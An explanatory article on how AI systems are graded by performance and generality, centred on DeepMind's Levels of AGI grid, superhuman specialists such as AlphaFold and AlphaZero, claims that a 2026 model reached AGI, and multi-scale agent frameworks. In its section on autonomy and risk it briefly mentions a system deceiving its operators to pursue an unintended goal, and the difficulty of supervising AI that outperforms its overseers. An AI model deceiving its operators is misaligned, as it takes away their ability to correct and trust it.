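# How AI systems are graded by performance and generality, and where superhuman specialists fall

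## What depth and breadth mean, and what a superhuman specialist is

AI researchers compare AI systems by performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a given task, and by generality, or breadth, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Several groups have built grading schemes from these two measures, and the best known comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing systems into a grid with levels of performance as rows and degrees of generality as columns.

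Comparing AlphaFold 2 with ChatGPT shows why people might want such a scheme. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, only predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, but Morris and colleagues judge that it does so better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, writes essays, translates, fixes computer code and does thousands of other things, some well and some badly. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as level with a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple programming, but only level with an unskilled person, or somewhat above, at most other tasks, including mathematics. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison still raises the question of whether a chatbot or AlphaFold is more advanced.

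### Performance, generality and the terms around them

Performance is measured one task at a time, and each task has its own unit. Chess players and chess programs have an Elo rating, which rises when they beat strong opponents. A protein structure predictor has an average error in ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Elo points can't be converted into ångströms, so grading schemes usually compare a system with a group of people, called the human baseline. The result is often a percentile. A system at the 90th percentile does the task better than 90% of the baseline.

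A system's percentile can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. A chess program that beats half of all tournament players would beat nearly every adult picked at random, so it could be placed at the 50th percentile or close to the 99th. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would grade a system's English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and argues that there is no single "human level", because people differ so much in their ability at any one kind of mental work.

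Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Measuring it requires a set of tasks and a threshold for passing them. Suppose the set holds 100 tasks and the threshold is the 50th percentile of skilled adults. A system that reaches the threshold on 60 of them has a breadth of 60. If the threshold rises to the 90th percentile, the same system may have a breadth of 5. Researchers use benchmarks to find out which tasks a system passes. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets different laboratories compare their systems fairly.

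People build narrow AI for one task or a small family of related tasks; Keep the Future Human gives chess programs and AlphaFold as examples. Such a system can be called a specialist, and a superhuman specialist does its task better than any person. A generalist is a system that its makers intend for a wide range of unrelated tasks. Most of today's generalists are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. A foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then put to many different uses, and large language models are the most familiar kind. The broad data may all come from one field, such as molecular biology, so a foundation model need not be a generalist.

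Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers disagree about the details, and Morris and colleagues review nine proposed definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan instead requires that a system be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic and take on almost any written task. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with a measure of performance, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet general in the sense AGI requires.

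In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist Musser reports OpenAI's claim that AGI may have arrived, or be about to arrive, with Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it was faster. Agüera y Arcas still holds that AGI came with the first language models. He treats the level of a system's intelligence as a dimension independent of its generality.

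### Four specialists

AlphaFold 2 and the game-playing programs Stockfish, AlphaGo and AlphaZero are common examples in arguments about depth and breadth. Morris and colleagues class all four as narrow and place them in the top two levels of the performance scale.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and, where they exist, the known shapes of a few relatives. It predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that starts from two tables, one that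 lines up the related sequences and another that holds information about every pair of amino acids in the chain. Forty-eight successive blocks of computation pass information back and forth between the tables. A final module then treats each amino acid as a small rigid body, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts and turns them into place. The network feeds its output back in and repeats the process several times.

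Jumper and colleagues trained an early version of AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and used it to predict the shapes of about 356,000 more sequences. They then trained the final version from scratch on a mixture of the more confident predictions and the real structures. In 2020 they entered it in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a blind test held every two years on proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These figures compare AlphaFold 2 with experiment and rival programs, with no human baseline. Even within its one task, its accuracy falls substantially when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins whose shape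 depends on contact with chains unlike their own.

Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers. Given a chess position, it outputs a move. It chooses the move by searching through possible continuations, assuming each side will play its best move, and it uses a technique called alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that cannot change the choice. The search needs a numerical score for the positions it reaches, and the way Stockfish calculates that score has changed completely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version, which added up features that experts had written by hand, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, each with a carefully tuned weight. In August 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network as an alternative, trained on the program's own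 evaluations of millions of positions, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten formula altogether. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of training positions, with scores from the neural network of Leela, a rival engine.

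AlphaGo takes in a position in the board game Go and outputs a move. Go was hard for earlier programs because the number of possible continuations is enormous and because it is hard to tell from a position who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used policy networks to pick out promising moves and value networks to judge positions. They trained the networks on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. During play, a search combines the networks' judgements with simulated games. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), calls it the first program to defeat a world champion at Go in *From games to biology and beyond*.

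AlphaZero did away with the human games. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and nothing more about how to play. Its single neural network f takes in a board position s and gives out two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the final result. In symbols, (p, v) = f(s). The network starts with random parameters θ, so at first it plays at random. Before each move, a search runs through simulated continuations and favours moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with a high v, and have had few visits so far. The search turns its visit counts into an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the program records the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and training then adjusts θ to make this quantity smaller:

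l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's predicted result was far from the actual one, −π · log p is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters from growing too big. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets to train on, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. That version of Stockfish used the handwritten formula, so the match does not show how AlphaZero would do against the current one.

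The 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues presents AlphaZero as a general-purpose algorithm and also applies it to Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost identical settings for all three games. But the team trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method is therefore general, although each trained network is a specialist. This probably explains why Morris and colleagues count AlphaZero as narrow, whereas *Keep the Future Human* lists its successor MuZero, which learns a game without being told the rules, among general-purpose systems.

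### Why a single ranking fails

It is hard to rank these four programs and a chatbot from weak to strong. Stockfish cannot take in an amino-acid sequence and AlphaFold 2 cannot take in a chess position, so no task allows a direct comparison between them. Percentiles help a little because they put chess and protein prediction on a common scale, but they still give a score for each task, and a ranking requires one score for each system.

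One way to rank systems is by their best task. All four specialists then rank above a middling chatbot, but so does a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic better than any person and so ties with AlphaFold 2. Musser contrasts the calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A ranking by best task ignores this generality, which is what makes language models interesting.

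The alternative is to take an average. On a set of 1,000 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, AlphaFold 2 would get 100 on one task and 0 on the other 999, for an average of 0.1. A chatbot that gets 50 on every task would average 50. But a program that gets 0.1 on every task, and is therefore useless for all of them, would have the same average as AlphaFold 2. The average also depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. If half of them were varieties of protein prediction that AlphaFold 2 does perfectly, it would average 50 and match the chatbot.

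One system is indisputably better than another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. AlphaFold 2 is better than the chatbot at predicting protein structures and worse at writing essays, so any formula that ranks one above the other has to decide how much each task matters. Keep the Future Human makes a related point about the phrase "human-level AI", noting that an AI system's strengths may be combined quite differently from a person's, which would leave it far better than people at some things and much worse at others. With separate scales for depth and breadth, a grader can record that AlphaFold 2 is very deep and very narrow, and that the chatbot is shallower and much broader, without deciding which matters more.

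Musser notes that current language models can call on other programs to cover their weak spots, and a chatbot with access to the chess engine Stockfish would play superhuman chess without having learned to. Graders must decide whether to grade the chatbot alone or the chatbot with its tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the human baseline may also use tools, including AI tools.

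Researchers have responded to the failure of the single ranking in several ways. Morris and colleagues rate each system on two scales, depth and breadth. Other schemes add more scales, because depth and breadth leave out things like how independently a system acts. An ability profile replaces the overall grade with a separate score for each of several abilities, as a school report does for subjects. Some researchers would rather grade how quickly a system learns something new than how much it can already do. The AI researcher Joscha Bach put a similar objection to Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first.

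## The Levels of AGI grid and its two separate scales

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put their grid online in November 2023 and published it the next year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their precedent is the scale of driving automation, which runs from no automation to full self-driving and gives carmakers and regulators shared terms for discussing progress. They wanted something similar for AI as a whole, so that people could compare models, assess risks and say how far a system has come towards AGI.

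### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from their review of nine earlier definitions of AGI. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This rules out the philosopher John Searle's notion of "strong AI", a program that really understands and has a mind. The team adds that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, asked for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Morris and colleagues drop that condition too, because today's most successful neural networks do not learn the way people do.

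The grid has separate scales for generality and performance because one of Morris and colleagues' principles is that a definition of AGI must cover both. Another principle limits the relevant tasks to cognitive and metacognitive ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help, and Morris and colleagues consider them essential to generality. Physical skill would widen a system's range but is not required, so a system that could not cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of the tests proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, could still be an AGI.

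Two more principles concern testing. A system counts as soon as someone has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work, since laws or ethical worries might keep a capable system out of workplaces. The tests should also have "ecological validity", meaning they resemble tasks people value in real life, even when an automatically marked quiz would be easier to run. Morris and colleagues define value broadly, including artistic and social tasks as well as paid work.

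Finally, *Levels of AGI* calls for a definition that describes a path with several stages rather than a single endpoint, so that rival definitions can be placed at different points along it. The paper puts the definition from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* at the lowest level of general AI, and OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, three levels higher. Between them, at the Competent level, it places Shanahan's definition and that of Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months.

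### The rows, the columns and the example systems

The Narrow column is for systems that do a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". The General column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Each row is a performance level with its own cut-off. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, Levels 2 to 4 compare it with adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 5 requires it to outperform everyone.

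| Level and cut-off | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, PaLI, Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; leading language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
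| 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman: better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

SHRDLU was an early program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. PaLI answers questions about pictures, and Imagen and DALL-E 2 generate images from descriptions. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small jobs that computers cannot, so it is general but has no AI in it. Earlier versions of the grid called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and many later works still use that name.

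Morris and colleagues describe the placements as approximate, because a firm classification would need a standard set of tests. AlphaFold is at Level 5 because they judge it better than the world's top scientists at its one task. AlphaGo is at Level 4, which fits its record, since it lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol. DALL-E 2 is at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but mistakes such as hands with the wrong number of fingers keep it out of Level 4. They say it may only be Competent (Level 2) in everyday use, because most users find it too hard to write the best prompts. The grid therefore rates what a system can do when used skilfully, which can be a level or more above what most users get.

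A calculator meets the Level 5 definition of superhuman performance at a narrow task, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it is not AI. That is a judgement about what kind of thing a calculator is, which is hard to reconcile with their principle that only capabilities matter. Stockfish also does a great deal of calculating, and its 2016 version evaluated positions with a handwritten formula. Counting Stockfish as AI but not the calculator requires a definition of AI, which the grid does not supply.

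The two scales are not completely separate at Level 5, Superhuman. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman general system might have abilities that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would then do a wider range of tasks than any system below it, so higher performance would bring greater generality.

### What the second scale adds

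The strongest argument for two scales is that performance and generality can change independently. If AlphaFold's predictions became twice as accurate, it still could not write a letter. A chatbot that learned a hundred more tasks at a beginner's level would become more general without getting better at anything it already did. On a single scale, both changes would have to count as the same kind of progress. On the grid, AlphaFold is at the highest performance level but still in the Narrow column. It can therefore be true both that AI became superhuman years ago and that superintelligence does not exist, because the first claim is about the Narrow cell of the Superhuman row and the second is about the General cell.

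The grid can also be used to answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs. They compared the chatbots with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every modern computer far exceeds it. Older AI, they said, did only the tasks its engineers had trained it for, while a language model can attempt a task its designers never thought of, given a description or a few examples. They considered the chatbots general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and ability to follow new instructions. They admitted that the chatbots invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but argued that fixing every flaw, including those that people have, would amount to building a superintelligence.

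Morris and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. Their Emerging AGI cell holds systems that have the breadth Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe but perform most tasks no better, or only somewhat better, than an unskilled person. The grid also weakens the point about flaws, because it has three levels between Emerging AGI and superintelligence. A system could make far fewer mistakes than the chatbots of 2023 and still fall well short of outperforming everyone.

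Part of the dispute is about facts, though. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that chatbots perform "competently" at nearly any information task with measurable results that people can pose in words. They gave no cut-off for competence. Morris and colleagues set one at the median skilled adult and judged that the same chatbots reached it only on some tasks. A reader who thinks the chatbots do better than that could keep the grid and move them up a row.

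Critics have complained that the generality scale has only two levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, proposes five instead.

### The rule for a general rating

A specialist's rating is its level on its one task. A general system performs at different levels on different tasks, so graders need a rule for combining them. Morris and colleagues rate it by the minimum performance it achieves over most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some.

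They do not write the rule as a formula, but one makes it easier to see what it does. Let n be the number of tasks, let qᵢ be the system's percentile among skilled adults on task i, and let c be the cut-off for a level. The share of tasks on which the system reaches the cut-off is

S(c) = (number of tasks with qᵢ ≥ c) / n

The system earns the level if S(c) ≥ s, where s is the share that counts as "most". Take again a system that reaches the 50th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 90th percentile on 5 of them. Then S(50) = 0.60 and S(90) = 0.05. If s is just over one half, the system is a Competent AGI. If s is 0.9, it is an Emerging AGI, as long as it at least matches an unskilled person on enough of the other tasks. Making it superhuman on its 5 best tasks would not change its rating in either case. When s is high, a system's rating depends on its weak tasks, whereas in an average a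 few very good results can make up for many poor ones.

Because the final rating leaves out so much, Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the full mix of levels in a model's documentation.

"Levels of AGI" is not quite consistent about s, the share of tasks a system must pass. It refers to "most" tasks when it introduces the levels. Its discussion of testing says that a system can be assumed to have a given level of generality if it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level, including new tasks that the testers add, because any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter in practice. It then gives no percentage, but suggests that the threshold would be very high and probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent even though they fail at plenty of tasks. It also says that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by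 finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. The system in the example would pass if a majority were enough but fail if s were 0.9, and the 40 tasks it failed would probably include some that most people can do.

The phrase "very high percentage" is probably the best guide to what Morris and colleagues intend, because it comes from the one passage where they discuss the share directly. They call the exact figure an open research question.

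*Levels of AGI* leaves two other questions open. The first is which tasks belong in the set, which matters as much as the share does. If testers added 50 easy writing tasks to the 100 in the example and the system passed them all, S(50) would rise from 0.60 to about 0.73 with no change in the system. The second is whether some tasks are compulsory, so that a system that failed them could not be rated general however many others it passed. The heading of the General column mentions metacognitive tasks, which suggests that they are compulsory, but the discussion of testing raises the question without answering it.

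Morris and colleagues describe a good benchmark but do not offer one, saying the job is too complex for one group and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. The benchmark would test language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn, and include open-ended tasks that people have to judge. It could borrow from psychologists' tests of human intelligence, but only after researchers check that those tests measure something meaningful in a machine. It would also be a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks, because no fixed list could cover everything that a general intelligence can do.

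### Autonomy and risk

A second table in the paper lists six levels of autonomy, which range from the person doing everything to the AI system acting alone. Morris and colleagues say that a system's performance and generality "unlock" these levels. Reaching a certain cell of the grid makes a level possible or likely to work, but the people who design and use the system can still choose a less autonomous one. For example, a teacher may want pupils to write without AI, however good the AI is at writing.

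| Role of the AI | Narrow system | General system | Risks they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: automates minor parts of a task | Competent (possibly Emerging) | None listed | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Expert (possibly Competent) | Emerging | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Expert | Competent (possibly Emerging) | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
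| Expert: leads, with guidance from a person | Possibly Exceptional | Expert | Mass loss of jobs, widespread listlessness, decline of human exceptionalism |
| Agent: acts fully autonomously | None listed | Exceptional or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Narrow systems need a higher performance level than general ones to fill the same role. A specialist is likely to work well as a consultant only at the Expert level, whereas Morris and colleagues think a general system can do so at Emerging, two levels lower. They explain that general systems are uneven, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can use it for those. Much of the gap therefore comes from how the systems are rated. A general system's rating tends to reflect its weaker tasks, while a specialist's rating reflects its performance on the task people use it for. On a single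 task, such as checking a contract, the two kinds of system may need to perform about equally well to be useful consultants.

AlphaFold is at Level 5, above the Exceptional level at which a narrow system might act as an expert, and Morris and colleagues use protein folding as their example of that role. But a biologist who uses AlphaFold 2 gives it a sequence and gets back a predicted shape, which sounds more like their description of a consultant. Superhuman performance at predicting shapes does not include deciding which protein to study next or when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the higher roles may only work well for systems with metacognitive skills, which the grid places in the General column.

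Self-driving cars fit the table less well. Morris and colleagues say that a car that could drive itself everywhere would probably be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI. Such a car would act on its own throughout its task, yet they list no narrow system under the agent role. They may have meant the role for systems that choose among many kinds of action, but they do not say so.

Morris and colleagues also use the grid to sort risks. They expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general systems below Expert, to come mostly from what people do, including accidental and deliberate misuse. At Expert AGI, they expect job losses and economic disruption, but fewer plain mistakes than at lower levels. They think extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators to pursue a goal that nobody intended, are most likely to appear at Exceptional AGI and above. They do not back this forecast with data,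 and they ask for a fuller analysis of each level. The forecast is about where harm comes from, not how bad it might be. A person who misused a superhuman specialist in biochemistry could do a great deal of damage, and Morris and colleagues list advanced biochemistry among the dangerous abilities that a benchmark might test, preferably in isolation.

### How researchers have used the grid

The grid caught on fairly quickly. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) described it as a framework gaining popularity and said its two scales made discussions of AGI clearer. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduced the grid and added an intermediate state between the two columns, as part of a proposed route from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI. DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treated the grid as a first step and broke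 human cognition down into separate abilities.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) incorrectly reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. They listed leading language models under Competent Narrow AI only for a subset of tasks, and rated them Emerging AGI overall.

DeepMind used Level 4, Exceptional AGI, to decide which systems its safety plan has to cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and defines Exceptional AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers conversation, reasoning, autonomous action and some kinds of self-improvement, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. "A wide range"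 is looser than "most", so this later definition does not settle the value of s either. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's public announcement of the plan, describes AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. That is closer to the Competent level than to Level 4, so DeepMind was using a much lower bar for the word AGI than for the systems it was planning for.

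The choice of Level 4 shapes the plan because a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults would outperform most of the people supervising it. Shah and colleagues say that supervision gets harder as that gap widens, so they want AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. They also assume that nothing in current methods will stop AI at the human level, and in a footnote they cite AlphaFold, which they say understands proteins intuitively far better than any person does. AlphaFold shows that AI can surpass people on one task, but it is weaker evidence that one system could surpass them on a wide range of tasks, which the grid treats as a separate achievement. They also argue in the footnote, without relying on specialist systems, that AI merely matching people could still accomplish more than they do if companies ran it at much greater speed and scale.

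In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) assesses how well different definitions of AGI could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. On a scale of high, partial or low, he rates Levels of AGI high on two of five criteria and partial on the other three. It rates high on generality, because breadth has its own scale, and on stating clearly whether AGI must be autonomous, because Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately. It rates partial on having a usable test, because Morris and colleagues describe what a benchmark should be like without building one, and on specifying the human comparison. It also rates partial on stability over time, because nobody has fixed a procedure for changing the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

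Aguilera Briones gives Morris and colleagues' definition a high score for generality, which looks generous by his own rules. A definition earns that score only if its range of domains is fixed before anyone tests a system, or if it requires a system to cope with conditions it was not prepared for. It earns partial marks if testers can choose the tasks when they apply it. Morris and colleagues name two columns in advance but leave the tasks to future testers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and gave all the scores himself, and he says independent raters still need to try his method.

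He also looks at who controls each definition. DeepMind staff wrote the levels and rated every chatbot in the grid, including competitors' models and Google's own Bard and Gemini. No outside body checks the ratings or hears appeals. He does not take this as evidence that the staff chose the Emerging rating to suit the company.

### Judging the models of late 2026

*Levels of AGI* labeled Competent AGI "not yet achieved" in 2023 and kept that label in its June 2024 version. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that a 2025 update did the same. He also reports that Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Both statements predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra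 debuts*, reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, reviewed the published evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had both declared that AGI had arrived without naming a definition or a test. It compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and frameworks, including Levels of AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

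These scores can't be converted directly into levels on the grid, because they are shares of problems solved and the grid uses percentiles among skilled adults. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would put it above the Competent cut-off for that task if the median skilled professional would score 30%, but below it if the median were 80%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly says that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

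One of Astra's results does include a human comparison, and it bears on learning new skills, which the General column specifically mentions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testers counted the actions people took to complete each level and used the median as a baseline. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize did not select these people for experience or ability with puzzles, so they do not clearly match the skilled adults in the grid, although it is hard to say who would count as skilled at an unfamiliar puzzle.

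Even this result depends on the set-up. Astra achieved it with software that carried its reasoning over from one step to the next. It scored 99.9% on the whole test with that software, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy optimization of its prompts. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its environments are closed puzzles with set rules and are much simpler than the real world.

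*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, also uses the word "competent", but on a different scale from the grid's. Its "competent AGI" is the first of four stages and describes a system that works effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. On DeepMind's grid, a system effective in only one domain would be a candidate for the Narrow column. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester's analysts based their verdict on learning, collaboration and tool-building, though they admit that Astra's learning lasts only for one session and its collaboration is still unreliable. The same article reports the AGI Society's more cautious conclusion that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is an AGI.

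Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* covers a *Nature* commentary in which the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argue, without using the grid, that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, they could be right about that, and the systems could still belong at the Emerging level, because the grid also rates performance.

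Anyone rating Astra also has to separate its results from those of other models. Around the time of the release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalize and check it. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread over several systems do not all belong to one of them, and a general rating on the grid applies to a single system.

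The old rating is nonetheless out of date, at least for mathematics. Morris and colleagues named mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right as the two areas that kept chatbots at the Emerging level in 2023. A model that solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems is no longer at the level of an unskilled person in mathematics. A grader who read the rule as a simple majority of tasks could reasonably argue for moving Astra up to Competent AGI. A grader who required a very high percentage would first need results on the many abilities for which, as the AGI Society found, no one has yet tested Astra directly.

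## Grading systems on more than two scales

DeepMind's grid has only two columns for generality, so a Go program and a car that drives itself around a city would both be Narrow, although the car has to do many more things. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind call the grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that people need to know how narrow or general a system is before they can forecast its effects.

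### Four scales for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They define agents as systems that pursue goals through increasingly complex actions, in several domains, with limited outside control. They drew the four properties from a comparison of seven definitions of an agent published between 1995 and 2024. Generality has the weakest support, since they admit that not all seven definitions mention it.

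Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars. An A.1 system does a single task, and a person directly supervises everything else. An A.2 system does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system needs no oversight. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system has limited and reliably aligned capabilities and its effects are fully contained.

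On the goal complexity scale, a GC.1 agent has a single goal that it can pursue fairly directly, while a GC.2 agent has a single goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions. A GC.3 agent breaks a complex goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 agent also has to balance many subgoals and put them in order. A GC.5 agent can generate its own goals and interpret vague ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that testers could roughly measure goal complexity by comparing the length of the plans an agent carries out with the length of those people need for similar tasks.

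Efficacy is how far an agent can affect its surroundings. It depends on how much control the agent has and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a closed space such as a game. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on the world directly.

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
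|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Outside the observation-only column, the grade is E = i + j − 1, where i is the degree of impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and j is the environment (1 for simulated, 2 for mediated, 3 for physical). One step up in impact therefore raises the grade as much as one step towards the physical world. An agent with full control of a simulated world gets E.3, the same as one with a small influence on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades only as a starting point and say that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

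Efficacy differs from performance on DeepMind's grid because it involves no comparison with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that only recommends trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. If the two programs picked the same trades, they would have the same performance, but the second would have much greater efficacy. A program that drives badly would also have high efficacy if it controlled a real car.

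Their generality scale replaces the grid's two columns with five levels and a zero:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0, null value | Nothing in any domain |
| G.1, single speciality | Master one task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related domains |
| G.2, task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games |
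| G.3, multiple task domain mastery | Work successfully in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4, majority task domain mastery | Work successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| G.5, fully general | Do all human cognitive tasks in all domains |

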